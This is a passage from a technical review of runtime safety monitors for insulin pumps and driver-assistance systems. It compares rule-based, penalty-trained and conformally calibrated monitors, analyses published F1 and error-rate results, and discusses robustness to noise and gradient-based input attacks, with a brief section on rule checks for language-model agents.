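Engineers can cover gaps in the rules by running them beside a plain network. The system can raise an alarm when either component does, or only when both do. Take 100 hazardous runs and 1,000 safe ones, and suppose the network misses 10 hazards and raises 50 false alarms, while the rules miss 20 hazards and raise 100 false alarms. If their errors are independent, the network also misses 10% of the 20 hazards that the rules miss, so an "either" alarm misses only two:

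| Alarm | Missed hazards | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 50 | 0.75 |
| Rules alone | 20 | 100 | 0.57 |
| Either, independent errors | 2 | 145 | 0.57 |
| Both, independent errors | 28 | 5 | 0.81 |
| Either, errors overlap fully | 10 | 100 | 0.62 |
| Both, errors overlap fully | 20 | 50 | 0.70 |

"Either" reduces misses but adds false alarms, and "both" does the opposite. "Both" has the higher F1 here, although it misses 28 hazards. "Either" may be the better choice if a missed hazard is much worse than a false alarm.

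In practice, the errors of the rules and the network fall somewhere between independent and fully overlapping. Both use the same glucose sensor, so they will tend to miss the same hazards. Training with the penalty probably increases the overlap, since it pushes the network to agree with the rules. An alarm that sounds when either one detects a hazard may therefore work better with a network trained without the penalty, even if that network is slightly less accurate alone.

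The joined alarms can be compared with a penalty through the idealised calculation used earlier for the penalty weight. That calculation gives the hazard rate a context must have before the monitor raises an alarm:

| Method | Hazard rate needed if the rules flag the context | Hazard rate needed if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 50% | 50% |
| Penalty, w = 1 | 25% | 75% |
| Either | 0% | 50% |
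| Both | 50% | no alarm at any rate |
| Rules alone | 0% | no alarm at any rate |

Unlike the penalty, "either" leaves the network's sensitivity unchanged where the rules raise no alarm, so a gap in the rules does no extra harm. It also guarantees an alarm whenever rule 10 applies, which a penalty cannot do. But the monitor keeps every false alarm that the rules produce. Engineers could limit these false alarms without retraining the network by letting only the most trusted rules raise an alarm on their own.

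Zhou and colleagues also tested a network that filters the alarms of the tuned-rule monitor. They trained an LSTM to estimate the time left before the hazard, and discarded alarms for which the estimate was too long, for example longer than the average time from fault to hazard. This cut the false-positive rate by 62% on Glucosym, 44% on T1DS2013 and 61% on OpenPilot. They do not report how many correct alarms the filter removed. On the pump, the estimates were wrong by 45 minutes on average, so the filter could easily discard a real early warning.

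### Turning held-out errors into a guarantee

Conformal calibration starts from a trained predictor and measures its errors on runs not used for training. Suppose a network predicts the satisfaction margin of "glucose stays above 70 for the next hour". Engineers run it on 19 held-out runs and record how much it overestimated the true margin in each, counting an underestimate as zero. They sort the 19 errors from smallest to largest and take the 18th, say 9 mg/dL. From then on, the monitor subtracts 9 from every prediction. A predicted margin of 12 becomes a lower bound of 3, so the monitor reports the patient as safe. If the predicted margin is 6, the lower bound is −3 and the monitor cannot confirm that the patient is safe.

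The guarantee comes from ranking the errors. If the new run is of the same kind as the 19 others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the errors are put in order. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest of the original errors is therefore at least 18 in 20, or 90%. In general, for n calibration runs and an accepted failure rate α, engineers take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine calibration runs, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99. The guarantee holds for any network, but a bad network has large errors, so the monitor can rarely confirm safety.

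The argument does assume exchangeability. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines this as calibration and test samples that have the same distribution and whose order does not matter. A new patient whose glucose falls faster than the calibration patients' glucose did breaks the assumption. The true failure rate could then be far above 10%, and the monitor's output would not show it.

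Calibration normally has to be repeated when the safety rule changes. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids this for rules that join basic statements with "and" and "or". One such statement is "the space ahead was clear throughout the last four steps". A network that sees only images predicts the margin of each statement, and a single calibration gives lower bounds on these margins. The lower bound for a rule is then the minimum of the bounds joined by "and" and the maximum of those joined by "or". If every individual bound is correct, the combined bound is correct too. For example, if the lower bounds are 3 for clearance and 1 for speed, the rule "clear and slow enough" has a lower bound of 1.

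They tested the monitor on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 50,000 scenes for training, 1,066 for calibration and 567 for testing. Each scene lasts 8.8 seconds. They aimed for 90% coverage and achieved it on every rule. The weaker form of the guarantee applies to one randomly chosen moment in a scene, while the stronger form applies to all moments at once. These are the results for four rules about the last four steps, ordered by how often each rule was really satisfied:

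| Steps that were safe | Steps reported safe, weaker guarantee | Unsafe steps wrongly reported safe, weaker guarantee | Steps reported safe, stronger guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.9% | none to report | 64.1% |
| 96% | 85.0% | 31.9% | 52.0% |
| 62% | 32.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| 40% | 21.2% | 2.0% | 3.6% |

The second row shows that a 90% guarantee can give little protection against rare dangers. The monitor reported nearly a third of the unsafe steps as safe. This is compatible with the guarantee because only 4% of the steps were unsafe, so these errors were little more than 1% of all steps. Under the stronger guarantee, the monitor reported no unsafe step as safe for any rule, but for the two hardest rules it could confirm safety less than 5% of the time.

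Engineers can apply the guarantee to hazards by calibrating only on hazardous runs. They record the network's highest output before the hazard in each run, then set the alarm threshold low enough to catch all but a chosen share of these runs. Kapoor and colleagues use a similar method for a monitor that compares camera images with a reference image. They tested it in a simulated driving task where the event to detect was reaching a goal, not a hazard. Compared with the threshold that gave the best F1, the method raised the share of true events detected from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered the share of detections that were correct from 0.87 to 0.79. F1 stayed at about 0.85, so the method mainly reduced missed events at the expense of more false detections.

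The pump patient with only about five hazardous validation runs has too little data for this approach. Even if engineers set the threshold at the lowest of the five scores, a new hazardous run has up to a one-in-six chance of scoring lower. For this patient, engineers could guarantee a miss rate of no more than 17%, but nothing about false alarms.

A penalty provides no comparable guarantee, however low the training loss. The loss measures fit only on the training traces, and a flexible network can match every label and rule verdict on those traces and still fail on the next run. The loss also can't be converted into a miss rate, because it combines different kinds of error. Conformal calibration works on a penalty-trained monitor too, so the two methods can be combined. If the penalty improves the network's predictions, the calibrated monitor should raise fewer false alarms than one trained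 without the penalty, at the same guaranteed miss rate. This comparison would also show whether the penalty improved the predictions or only shifted the alarm threshold.

### Learning the formula itself

A tuned-rule monitor learns the numbers in a formula whose structure comes from experts. Other methods learn the structure too, which helps when the experts' rule uses quantities that the system cannot measure. *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stay between 5 and 15 metres behind another. The simulator provides the true distance, but the car has only a camera and its own controls. The researchers use the true distance to label each simulated run as safe or unsafe, then search for an STL formula over the camera data that separates the two groups.

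The search starts with a random formula from a set that the user allows, and a standard optimiser chooses the numbers in it. The program then repeatedly replaces a random part of the formula, refits the numbers and compares the new formula with the old one. It always keeps an improvement. It also accepts some worse formulas, often at first and less as the search goes on, which helps it avoid getting stuck.

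Unsafe runs are rare, so the cost function has to penalize a formula that is always true. In the researchers' second example, where a car has to avoid traffic cones, only 5% of the runs were unsafe, so such a formula would be 95% accurate. Their cost therefore adds the error rate among safe runs to the error rate among unsafe runs, plus half the average size of the wrong margins in each group, plus 2 for each group in which more than 70% of the verdicts are wrong. The always-true formula misses every unsafe run, so its cost is at least 3, while a formula that is wrong on 20% of each group has a cost of at most 1.4.

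The final monitor adds up the margins of ten formulas. For example, three formulas with margins of +0.05, +0.04 and −0.30 have a sum of −0.21, so the monitor raises an alarm, although a majority vote would classify the run as safe. In the car-following test, the monitor detected 53 of 69 unsafe runs on average, with an F1 of 0.84. In the traffic-cone test, its F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.73 when using only the formula with the largest margin. Two of the three older methods classified every car-following run as safe. These methods minimise the overall error rate, so the comparison mainly shows that this objective fails when hazards are rare. Learning the ten formulas took 16 hours for car-following and 1.3 hours for the cones.

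Nesterini and colleagues present their formulas as easy to interpret. One requires that, from some point at least 321 steps into the run, the number of black pixels in the image stays below 38. On a long enough finished recording, this is true exactly when the last image has fewer than 38 black pixels, because the final stretch can consist of that image alone. The formula therefore amounts to a threshold on one image, although it is written as a temporal rule. It also depends on the colour of the objects in the simulator, so a light-coloured obstacle would not trigger it.

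The test was easier than real use in one respect. The researchers cut the last 100 steps from each run and evaluated the formula once, at the cut. On the road, nobody knows when a collision is 100 steps away, so the monitor would have to evaluate the formula continually, and each evaluation could raise a false alarm.

A learned formula can also be impossible to check while a system is running, such as "whenever x is positive, y later becomes negative" with no time limit. However long the monitor waits, later readings could still satisfy the rule or break it. In *Learning What to Monitor*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues exclude such formulas by allowing only conditions about the past, which must hold either always or at least once. For example, a monitor can check "every grant follows an earlier request" as soon as a grant occurs. Their program starts with the engineers' rules and adds formulas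 as failures accumulate, repeatedly varying candidates and keeping the best. They report that the larger set of rules detects failures earlier on several public datasets.

A learned formula reflects only recorded failures, unlike rules from a hazard analysis. It can still reveal a context that experts overlooked, and they can read the formula and reject it if it describes a quirk of the simulator.

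### Rules for language-model agents

Recent systems also enforce temporal rules at run time on language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as reading a file or making a payment. A rule might allow a refund only after an identity check, which has the same form as the request-and-grant example of Brunello and colleagues. A separate program logs the agent's actions, checks the rule before each new one and blocks a refund if the log contains no identity check. A rule like this needs no trained classifier because the log shows whether the condition holds. A trained monitor might be useful for harms that are hard to express as a rule about logged actions, but the pump and driving experiments give no evidence on whether a temporal-logic penalty would improve such a monitor.

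## Accuracy on held-out traces from the same simulators

Penalty training raised the F1 of some monitors and lowered that of others in its main test, which compared plain and penalty-trained networks on two insulin-pump simulators and on OpenPilot. The penalty-trained monitors often raised fewer false alarms but missed more hazards. Zhou and colleagues published the test in *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* in 2024, in the same paper that earlier sections used to describe the penalty.

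### Runs, networks and the split

The pump data consist of 8,820 runs on each simulator, 882 for each of ten patients. The driving data consist of 4,800 runs of 30 seconds, 1,200 for each of four situations that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration considers high-risk. In these situations, the vehicle ahead drives steadily at 40 mph, speeds up and then slows down, slows down and then speeds up, or brakes to a stop. The researchers injected a fault into every run.

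For each patient or vehicle, Zhou and colleagues trained an MLP and an LSTM on labels alone, and then trained the same two networks with the penalty. They used both an 80/20 split by trace and four-fold cross-validation, which normally holds out 25% of the data in each round. They do not explain how they combined cross-validation with the 80/20 split.

The test traces were probably very similar to the training traces. In *KnowSafe*, Zhou and colleagues get the same number of runs per patient by combining 3 fault start times, 3 durations, 7 starting glucose levels and 14 fault values. If the main experiment used the same combinations, each test run differs from six other runs only in the patient's starting glucose. With a random 80/20 split, about five of those six would be in the training set. The scores would then mostly measure how well a monitor interpolates between runs it was trained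 on.

### F1 by sample and by simulation

The full comparison includes the tuned-rule monitor:

| Simulator and network | F1 by sample, plain → penalty | Tuned rules, by sample | F1 by simulation, plain → penalty | Tuned rules, by simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucosym, MLP | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Glucosym, LSTM | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.78 → 0.87 | 0.86 |
| T1DS2013, MLP | 0.71 → 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.91 |
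| T1DS2013, LSTM | 0.95 → 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.87 → 0.92 | 0.91 |
| OpenPilot, MLP | 0.93 → 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.88 → 0.84 | 0.93 |
| OpenPilot, LSTM | 0.99 → 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 → 0.80 | 0.93 |

The penalty improved results in three of the six comparisons and worsened them in the other three when results were scored by sample. When they were scored by simulation, the penalty improved results in three of the four pump comparisons, made no difference in the fourth, and made both driving monitors worse.

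The LSTM on T1DS2013 did worse under one way of counting and better under the other. Counting by simulation favours a monitor that raises few alarms, as long as it raises at least one in each hazardous part.

The tuned rules score higher than every penalty-trained network when results are scored by sample. When they are scored by simulation, the penalty-trained LSTM scores 0.01 higher than the rules on both pump simulators and 0.13 lower on OpenPilot. The journal paper's abstract reports an increase in F1 of "up to 4.7 times", but this figure compares the tuned rules with the physical model of the car (0.97 against 0.17) and doesn't measure the effect of the penalty.

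Some simpler changes had larger effects than the penalty. On T1DS2013, Zhou and colleagues raised the MLP's simulation-level F1 from 0.68 to 0.78 by giving it the average over a sequence of commands instead of a single command. Adding the penalty to that version left the score at 0.78.

### More missed hazards, fewer false alarms

The error rates show what changed behind each F1 score:

| Simulator and network | Missed hazards, by sample | False alarms, by sample | Missed hazards, by simulation | False alarms, by simulation |
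|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucosym, MLP | 0.07 → 0.05 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.06 → 0.05 | 0.13 → 0.12 |
| Glucosym, LSTM | 0.06 → 0.23 | 0.04 → 0.00 | 0.06 → 0.15 | 0.16 → 0.03 |
| T1DS2013, MLP | 0.56 (probably 0.44) → 0.27 | <0.01 → 0.01 | 0.28 → 0.18 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| T1DS2013, LSTM | 0.06 → 0.17 | <0.01 → 0.00 | 0.06 → 0.10 | 0.08 → 0.02 |
| OpenPilot, MLP | 0.11 → 0.19 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.09 → 0.15 | 0.06 → 0.06 |
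| OpenPilot, LSTM | <0.01 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.03 | <0.01 → 0.00 | 0.05 → 0.18 |

The miss rate of 0.56 for the plain MLP on T1DS2013 is probably a misprint. A monitor that misses 56% of hazards can have an F1 of at most 0.61, even with no false alarms, but the table gives 0.71. The text of the journal paper also gives the fall in misses as 38.6%, which matches a drop from 0.44 to 0.27, whereas a drop from 0.56 would be 52%. Most likely, 0.56 is the share of hazards the monitor caught. The penalty still helped this monitor considerably, though less than the table suggests.

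Engineers can reduce misses in a plain network by lowering its alarm threshold, but false alarms then rise, and raising the threshold has the opposite effect. A penalty-trained monitor is therefore clearly better only if one error rate falls and the other does not rise. Of the six monitors, only the MLP on Glucosym meets this condition, and its error rates fell by just one or two percentage points. The MLP on OpenPilot is clearly worse because it missed more hazards without raising fewer false alarms. In the other four, one error rate fell and the other rose.

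The exchange is largest for the LSTM on Glucosym. The published scores imply that about 24% of the trace parts contain a hazard. Out of 1,000 parts, 240 would then be hazardous and 760 safe, which gives these approximate counts:

| LSTM on Glucosym | Hazardous parts with no alarm | Safe parts with a false alarm | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 14 | 122 | 0.77 |
| Penalty-trained | 36 | 23 | 0.87 |

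With the penalty, the monitor raises 99 fewer false alarms but misses 22 more hazards. F1 rises because it weights both kinds of error equally. If a missed hazard is more than about four and a half times as bad as a false alarm, the plain monitor is the better choice. On T1DS2013, the threshold is a little over four times.

A miss probably is that much worse than a false alarm in the researchers' intended use. Zhou and colleagues assume that an alarm prompts the patient to check the pump's command by hand, so a false alarm may bother the patient but causes no hazard. Under that assumption, the LSTM has a worse balance of errors on both pump simulators, despite its higher F1. False alarms are more serious if the pump corrects doses automatically, because such corrections introduced new hazards in the group's earlier experiment.

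For the MLP on T1DS2013, the trade-off was reversed and more useful. The plain version raised hardly any false alarms but missed nearly half the hazards, so it needed to raise more alarms. In the 2022 workshop paper, Zhou and colleagues found that even random noise in the inputs raised this monitor's F1, and they suggest that the noise triggered alarms the monitor would not otherwise have raised. A lower alarm threshold might therefore have achieved much of what the penalty did, without retraining.

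Neither paper reports results at other thresholds. To test whether the penalty does more than shift the balance between missed hazards and false alarms, one would lower the plain MLP's threshold until it missed 27% of the hazards, as the penalty-trained version did, and then compare the two models' false alarms.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how long before the hazard each monitor raised its alarm. The tuned rules gave an average of about 100 minutes' warning on the pump. The warning times of the plain networks varied widely, and the researchers describe those of the penalty-trained networks as more stable. A missed hazard has no warning time, so if the penalty-trained LSTM misses mainly the hazards that are hard to predict early, its warning times will look more stable for that reason alone.

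### Why the driving monitors got worse

Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor driving results to the rules in the penalty, which used thresholds that they had not fitted to data. They tested the same rules as a monitor on their own, and the quality differed greatly between simulators:

| Simulator | False alarms, unfitted rules | Missed hazards, unfitted rules | F1, unfitted → fitted thresholds |
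|---|---|---|---|
| Glucosym | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.81 → 0.96 |
| T1DS2013 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.89 → 0.97 |
| OpenPilot | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.66 → 0.97 |

On OpenPilot, the unfitted rules raise an alarm on 29% of safe samples, so a network that learns to agree with them should raise more false alarms. The LSTM's false-positive rate, counted by simulation, did rise from 0.05 to 0.18. The MLP fits this explanation less well, because its false alarms stayed the same while its misses rose.

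The results on T1DS2013 are harder to reconcile with the explanation. The unfitted rules missed only 4% of the hazards there, yet the penalty raised the LSTM's miss rate from 6% to 17%. Even a monitor that missed every hazard that either the rules or the plain LSTM missed would miss at most about 10%.

The difference in timing between labels and verdicts might account for this. A pump sample can have label 1 hours before the hazard, whereas the verdict is 1 only while the dangerous context and command are both present. For the other samples before the hazard, the label is 1 but the penalty lowers the output, consistent with the threshold shift derived for the penalty weight. The rules' low miss rate does not reflect these samples, because one alarm covers the rest of the tolerance window. The timing difference would explain why both pump LSTMs missed more hazards and raised fewer false alarms.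 It would not explain why the MLPs missed fewer hazards, and nobody has tested this explanation.

An easy way to test the journal paper's explanation would be to train a network with the fitted thresholds in the penalty. Zhou and colleagues do not report doing this. If their explanation is right, both driving monitors should improve, since fitting the thresholds cut the rules' own false-positive rate on OpenPilot from 0.29 to below 0.01. The comparison with the tuned rules would still matter, because rules with an F1 of 0.97 leave a network little room to improve on them.

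### The same network with two different scores

The 2022 workshop paper by Zhou and colleagues reports sample-level scores for the same four kinds of network on both pump simulators. Seven of the eight pairs of accuracy and F1 are identical to those in the journal paper. The exception is the plain LSTM on Glucosym:

| Source | Plain LSTM, accuracy and F1 | Penalty-trained LSTM, accuracy and F1 | Change in F1 |
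|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 workshop paper | 0.98, 0.93 | 0.97, 0.86 | −0.07 |
| Journal paper | 0.96, 0.81 | 0.97, 0.86 | +0.05 |

Whether the penalty helps this network depends on the baseline, and neither paper explains why the baselines differ. The workshop paper lists 8,800 runs instead of 8,820, too small a difference to matter. Both papers describe a two-layer LSTM with 128 and 64 units, 30 minutes of input and the same learning rate. The journal paper also describes early stopping and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If these settings had changed between the papers, the other networks' scores should have changed too.

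A single misprinted digit is also unlikely, because both accuracy and F1 differ between the papers, and the two scores are consistent with each other within each paper. The researchers may have retrained the plain LSTM and obtained a different result.

The lower score is more surprising. In the journal paper, the plain LSTM scores 0.24 higher than the plain MLP on T1DS2013 and 0.06 higher on OpenPilot, but 0.08 lower on Glucosym. With the workshop paper's Glucosym score of 0.93, the LSTM would be ahead on all three simulators.

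With that baseline, the penalty improves the MLP's sample-level results on both pump simulators and worsens the LSTM's on all three systems. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the workshop paper that the penalty did not improve the LSTM's F1, and they describe its accuracy as comparable. The largest simulation-level gain, from 0.78 to 0.87, also comes from the journal paper's weaker LSTM, and the workshop paper has no simulation-level scores to compare it with.

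### Differences that could be chance

Training starts from random weights, so training a network twice on the same data gives two somewhat different monitors. Neither paper reports significance tests or confidence intervals for the F1 scores, or results from repeated training with different random seeds. The scores are averages over patients and cross-validation rounds, which reduces the randomness but does not show how much remains.

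The two scores for the plain LSTM differ by 0.12, which is more than any change the penalty produced in F1 by sample. If retraining alone caused this difference, none of the smaller effects would be reliable, including the gain of 0.02 for the MLP on Glucosym. If the cause was something else, such as a change in the data or code, the normal variation between training runs could be much smaller.

Individual patients also contribute few hazards. For the Glucosym patient with the lowest hazard rate, only about 12 of the 176 test traces would contain a hazard, so one more miss would raise that patient's miss rate by about eight percentage points.

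Both papers give only average scores, so readers cannot tell whether an improvement came from most patients or from one or two. Because each patient has a separate network, individual scores would help show whether the penalty had an effect. If it had none, the monitor for each of the ten Glucosym patients would be equally likely to get better or worse. All ten would change in the same direction only about 0.2% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence of an effect. A split of seven to three or wider would occur by chance about a third of the time.

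### When the researchers recommend the penalty

Zhou and colleagues conclude that monitors combining expert rules with data outperform those based on either alone in most situations. Both the tuned rules and the penalty-trained networks combine the two, and the tuned rules have the stronger results. Zhou and colleagues also write that the penalty-trained networks do slightly better than the tuned rules on the pump. This is true of the LSTM when scored by simulation, where it leads by 0.01, but when scored by sample, the tuned rules lead the penalty-trained networks by 0.05 to 0.15.

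Zhou and colleagues argue for the penalty mainly on practical grounds. A tuned-rule monitor needs a complete set of rules, which may be difficult to write for a more complex system. They report that a penalty-trained network does about as well as a plain one even when the rules are incomplete, and that it is easier to implement. They recommend it to engineers with enough balanced training data and computing power. For systems with few examples of one class, little computing power or strict transparency requirements, they recommend fitting the thresholds.

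The experiment does not test the main part of this argument, that the penalty handles incomplete rules better, because the pump and driving rules came from a systematic analysis of a small set of variables and, with fitted thresholds, caught at least 95% of the hazards. One could test it by removing some of the twelve pump rules and measuring how quickly each method gets worse. The OpenPilot results suggest that rules with poor thresholds can make a network trained with the penalty worse than one trained without it, so the effect of missing rules is hard to predict.

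### Replications and related monitors

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication. Zhou and colleagues have made their simulation environment public, so another group could attempt one. A replication would need to establish the plain LSTM's score, train each network several times and state the penalty weight.

The closest supporting evidence is in *KnowSafe* by Zhou and colleagues, where forecasters trained with a penalty had lower error rates. That paper comes from the same group and uses the same two pump simulators. Its penalty limits how fast a forecast can change, so the result does not show that a penalty for predictions that contradict a rule's verdict works.

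The more recent *LogiC-Diff* (An, Stankovic and Ma, 2026) uses temporal rules differently, applying STL rules while a forecasting system is running. It first finds the smallest change that would make the incoming measurements satisfy the rules. For the rule "always at least 70" and readings of 95, 84, 76 and 66, it would change only the last reading, to 70. A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data, produces its own repaired version, and the method blends the two repairs. It then refines the forecast in a similar way.

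An and colleagues tested the method on traffic, air-quality and drone data under faults and attacks. They report lower forecast errors and better compliance with the rules than several alternatives, including networks trained with a logic penalty. The comparison is relevant to choosing between using rules in training and at run time, but it measures forecasts rather than hazard alarms. As with penalties on forecasts, a safety rule can do harm here, because if the reading of 66 is real, the repair conceals the low glucose.

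In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin and Dutta (2025) predict safety violations by forecasting the system's path and checking the forecast against an STL rule. Their monitor adjusts for forecast errors with a form of conformal prediction that adapts as new data arrive, and it continues to train while in use. They report that it detects a high share of violations in good time, but their method does not rely on a specification penalty.

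In *MORTAR* (2024), a network learns to predict the STL satisfaction margin after a proposed action. If the prediction falls below a threshold, the system treats the action as unsafe and uses the network's gradient to look for a safer one. For the pump, such a network could predict how far above 70 glucose will stay after a dose. The training target is calculated by applying the rule to what happened later in the run, so training needs no penalty weight and no separate label that could conflict with the rule. The target also distinguishes a near miss from a severe violation.

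## Noisy and adversarially altered inputs

The comparison on held-out traces used clean measurements, but real glucose sensors make random errors, and an intruder who tampers with the pump's data may also alter the monitor's input. In their 2022 workshop paper, Zhou and colleagues tested whether penalty training makes the monitors less sensitive to such changes. They compared plain and penalty-trained MLPs and LSTMs on the two pump simulators, but not on OpenPilot.

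### Three tests and their results

The mildest test adds Gaussian noise, random errors that follow a bell curve, to the sensor data. Zhou and colleagues used five noise levels, from 0.1 to 1 standard deviation of the data. They avoided larger errors because existing fault detectors might detect them.

The second test uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which calculates a small input change that is likely to cause an error. FGSM computes this change in a single step from the network's gradient, so it needs full access to the network. In one example, the controller kept the insulin unchanged, and a plain monitor classified this as unsafe with 93.39% confidence. After a tiny change to the inputs, the monitor classified the same situation as safe with 99.98% confidence.

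The third test assumes no access to the monitor's internals. The researchers calculated the input changes on a substitute network, a small MLP trained on the monitor's inputs and outputs, then applied them to the monitor's inputs.

| Test | Inputs changed | Access to the monitor | Reduction in flip rate from the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | sensor readings | none | up to 22.2% on average |
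| FGSM | sensor readings and commands | full | up to 54.2% on average |
| Transferred FGSM | sensor readings and commands | answers to queries | over 90% |

These are relative reductions, so a cut of 54.2% would lower a flip rate of 0.40 to 0.18. The words "up to" suggest that the first two figures are the best of several averages, so the typical reduction was probably smaller.

Noise lowered the plain LSTM's F1 on Glucosym by 36.8% and the plain MLP's by 9.1%. If these are relative drops, the LSTM fell from 0.93 to about 0.59 and the MLP from 0.89 to about 0.81. The researchers suggest that the LSTM is more sensitive because disturbances accumulate over the sequence it reads. Averaging could also have protected the MLP, because if the researchers added the noise before averaging six readings, the MLP's input errors were about 2.4 times smaller than the LSTM's.

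On both simulators, the penalty-trained monitors had higher F1 scores under noise and FGSM than the plain ones. The penalty-trained LSTM had the highest F1 under FGSM, although the plain LSTM scored higher on clean inputs. This is the paper's strongest result for the penalty because it concerns whether predictions are correct as well as whether they are stable. The researchers do not report repeated training runs or confidence intervals for these scores or the clean ones.

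### What the flip rate leaves out

A monitor can lower its flip rate by raising fewer alarms, although the F1 results rule out the extreme case of a monitor that gets a perfect flip rate by never raising one. Suppose a disturbance silences half of a monitor's alarms and triggers no new ones. Out of 1,000 samples, a monitor with 130 alarms has a flip rate of 6.5%, and one with 80 alarms has a flip rate of 4%. The second rate is 38% lower, even though an alarm is equally likely to be silenced in either monitor.

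This matters for the LSTM on Glucosym because the penalty-trained version missed more hazards and raised fewer false alarms on clean inputs. Engineers could separate the two effects by reporting the share of alarms that disappear and the share of samples without an alarm that gain one.

The flip rate also counts corrections as errors, including the extra hazards that the plain MLP on T1DS2013 caught under noise. An invented example with a similar miss rate shows the effect:

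| 1,000 samples, 100 of them hazardous | Hazards caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 56 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Noisy inputs | 76 | 25 | 0.76 |

If no alarm disappears, 40 predictions have changed, so the flip rate is 4%. Half of those changes were improvements.

FGSM has a different bias. It pushes the output away from the correct label, so if a monitor already misses a hazard, the attack usually makes it more confident in its wrong answer rather than flipping its prediction. A monitor with more errors on clean inputs therefore has fewer predictions for the attack to flip.

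Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, distinguish standard robustness, where a small change to the input leaves the output nearly the same, from classification robustness, where the output stays correct. They note that training for one kind of robustness does not necessarily provide another. Classification robustness matters more for a safety monitor. Measuring it requires counting missed hazards and false alarms under each disturbance, because missed hazards could increase even when F1 on noisy inputs is high.

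### Why rule verdicts could steady the output

A rule's verdict changes only when an input crosses a boundary. If a patient's glucose is 50 mg/dL with insulin still running, a sensor that reads 10 mg/dL too high still gives a value below rule 10's threshold of 70, so the verdict stays the same. Training a network to agree with this verdict therefore encourages similar outputs for all readings below 70.

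The idealised calculation used earlier for the penalty weight shows a second effect. The monitor raises an alarm when the network's score, or logit, is above zero, so a disturbance has to push the score past zero to change the decision. These are the best scores without a penalty and with a weight of 1:

| Do the rules flag the context? | Hazard rate | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
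|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 90% | 2.20 | 2.92 |
| yes | 10% | −2.20 | −0.77 |
| no | 90% | 2.20 | 0.77 |
| no | 10% | −2.20 | −2.92 |

The penalty moves the score further from zero where rules and labels agree, and closer to zero where they disagree. Since they agree on most samples, the overall flip rate can fall even if predictions on the rest become more fragile. But the extra distance from zero gives no protection if training also makes the score more sensitive to the inputs.

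The rule penalty can also make a monitor more sensitive to sensor errors near a rule's boundary. Suppose the controller has reduced the insulin without stopping it, and a hazard follows 30% of the time whether glucose is 69 or 71 mg/dL. An ideal network trained without the penalty outputs 0.30 in both cases and raises no alarm. With a penalty weight of 1, the best output is 0.55 at 69, where rule 10 applies, and 0.16 at 71, where no rule does. A sensor error of 2 mg/dL can then change the decision. A real network would spread this jump over a wider range of readings.

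Many of the pump rules in the journal paper by Zhou and colleagues depend on whether glucose or insulin on board is rising or falling, and noise can easily reverse the measured trend. Suppose glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL per step, the standard deviation of the data is 40 mg/dL, and the monitor fits a line through six readings. Noise of 0.1 standard deviations makes the line slope the wrong way about 2% of the time, while noise of 0.5 standard deviations does so about 34% of the time. If training with the penalty makes the network rely on the direction of the trend, its output could become less stable for patients whose glucose is nearly steady.

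The measured flip rates suggest that the steadying effect was larger on average. Calculating flip rates separately for samples near a rule boundary would show whether those samples became less stable.

### When a small gradient hides a weakness

A gradient-based test can miss a network's errors because the gradient no longer helps to find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes this problem, called gradient masking, and *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists it among the most common reasons a defence wrongly appears to work.

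One cause is saturation. The cross-entropy gradient, p − y, shrinks as the network becomes confident in the correct answer. When the label is 1 and the score is above about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1, so the calculated gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. A small but nonzero gradient does not cause this problem, because FGSM uses only the gradient's sign.

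*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) gives the example of an image classifier whose gradient vanished for almost every input value, which made a 100-step test ineffective. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant, which does not change the predicted class, made the test much more accurate.

The penalty probably adds little to saturation directly. In the idealised calculation, it raises a confident sample's score by about ln(1 + w) if the rules agree with the label, or 0.7 for a weight of 1. The two confidence values in Zhou and colleagues' example correspond to scores with magnitudes of about 2.6 and 8.5, well below 17. But those values come from a plain monitor, and the researchers do not report how confident the penalty-trained monitors were.

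Penalties can also mask gradients in other ways. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found that two penalties on the scores of image classifiers made damaging changes harder to find with gradients, but did not make the classifiers more robust. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) similarly reports that, without adversarial training, which trains a network on altered inputs, classifiers with score penalties had zero accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs under a strong targeted test. With adversarial training, the penalties could improve robustness.

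Zhou and colleagues describe gradient masking as a defence that adds a penalty to produce near-zero gradients. They say their own method differs because it uses expert knowledge, but they do not report checking whether it also masks gradients. Their other two tests still provide some evidence.

The noise test does not use gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain the 22.2% reduction there. The reduction under FGSM was more than twice as large. Masking might explain part of the difference, but FGSM also changes the commands, which the safety rules use.

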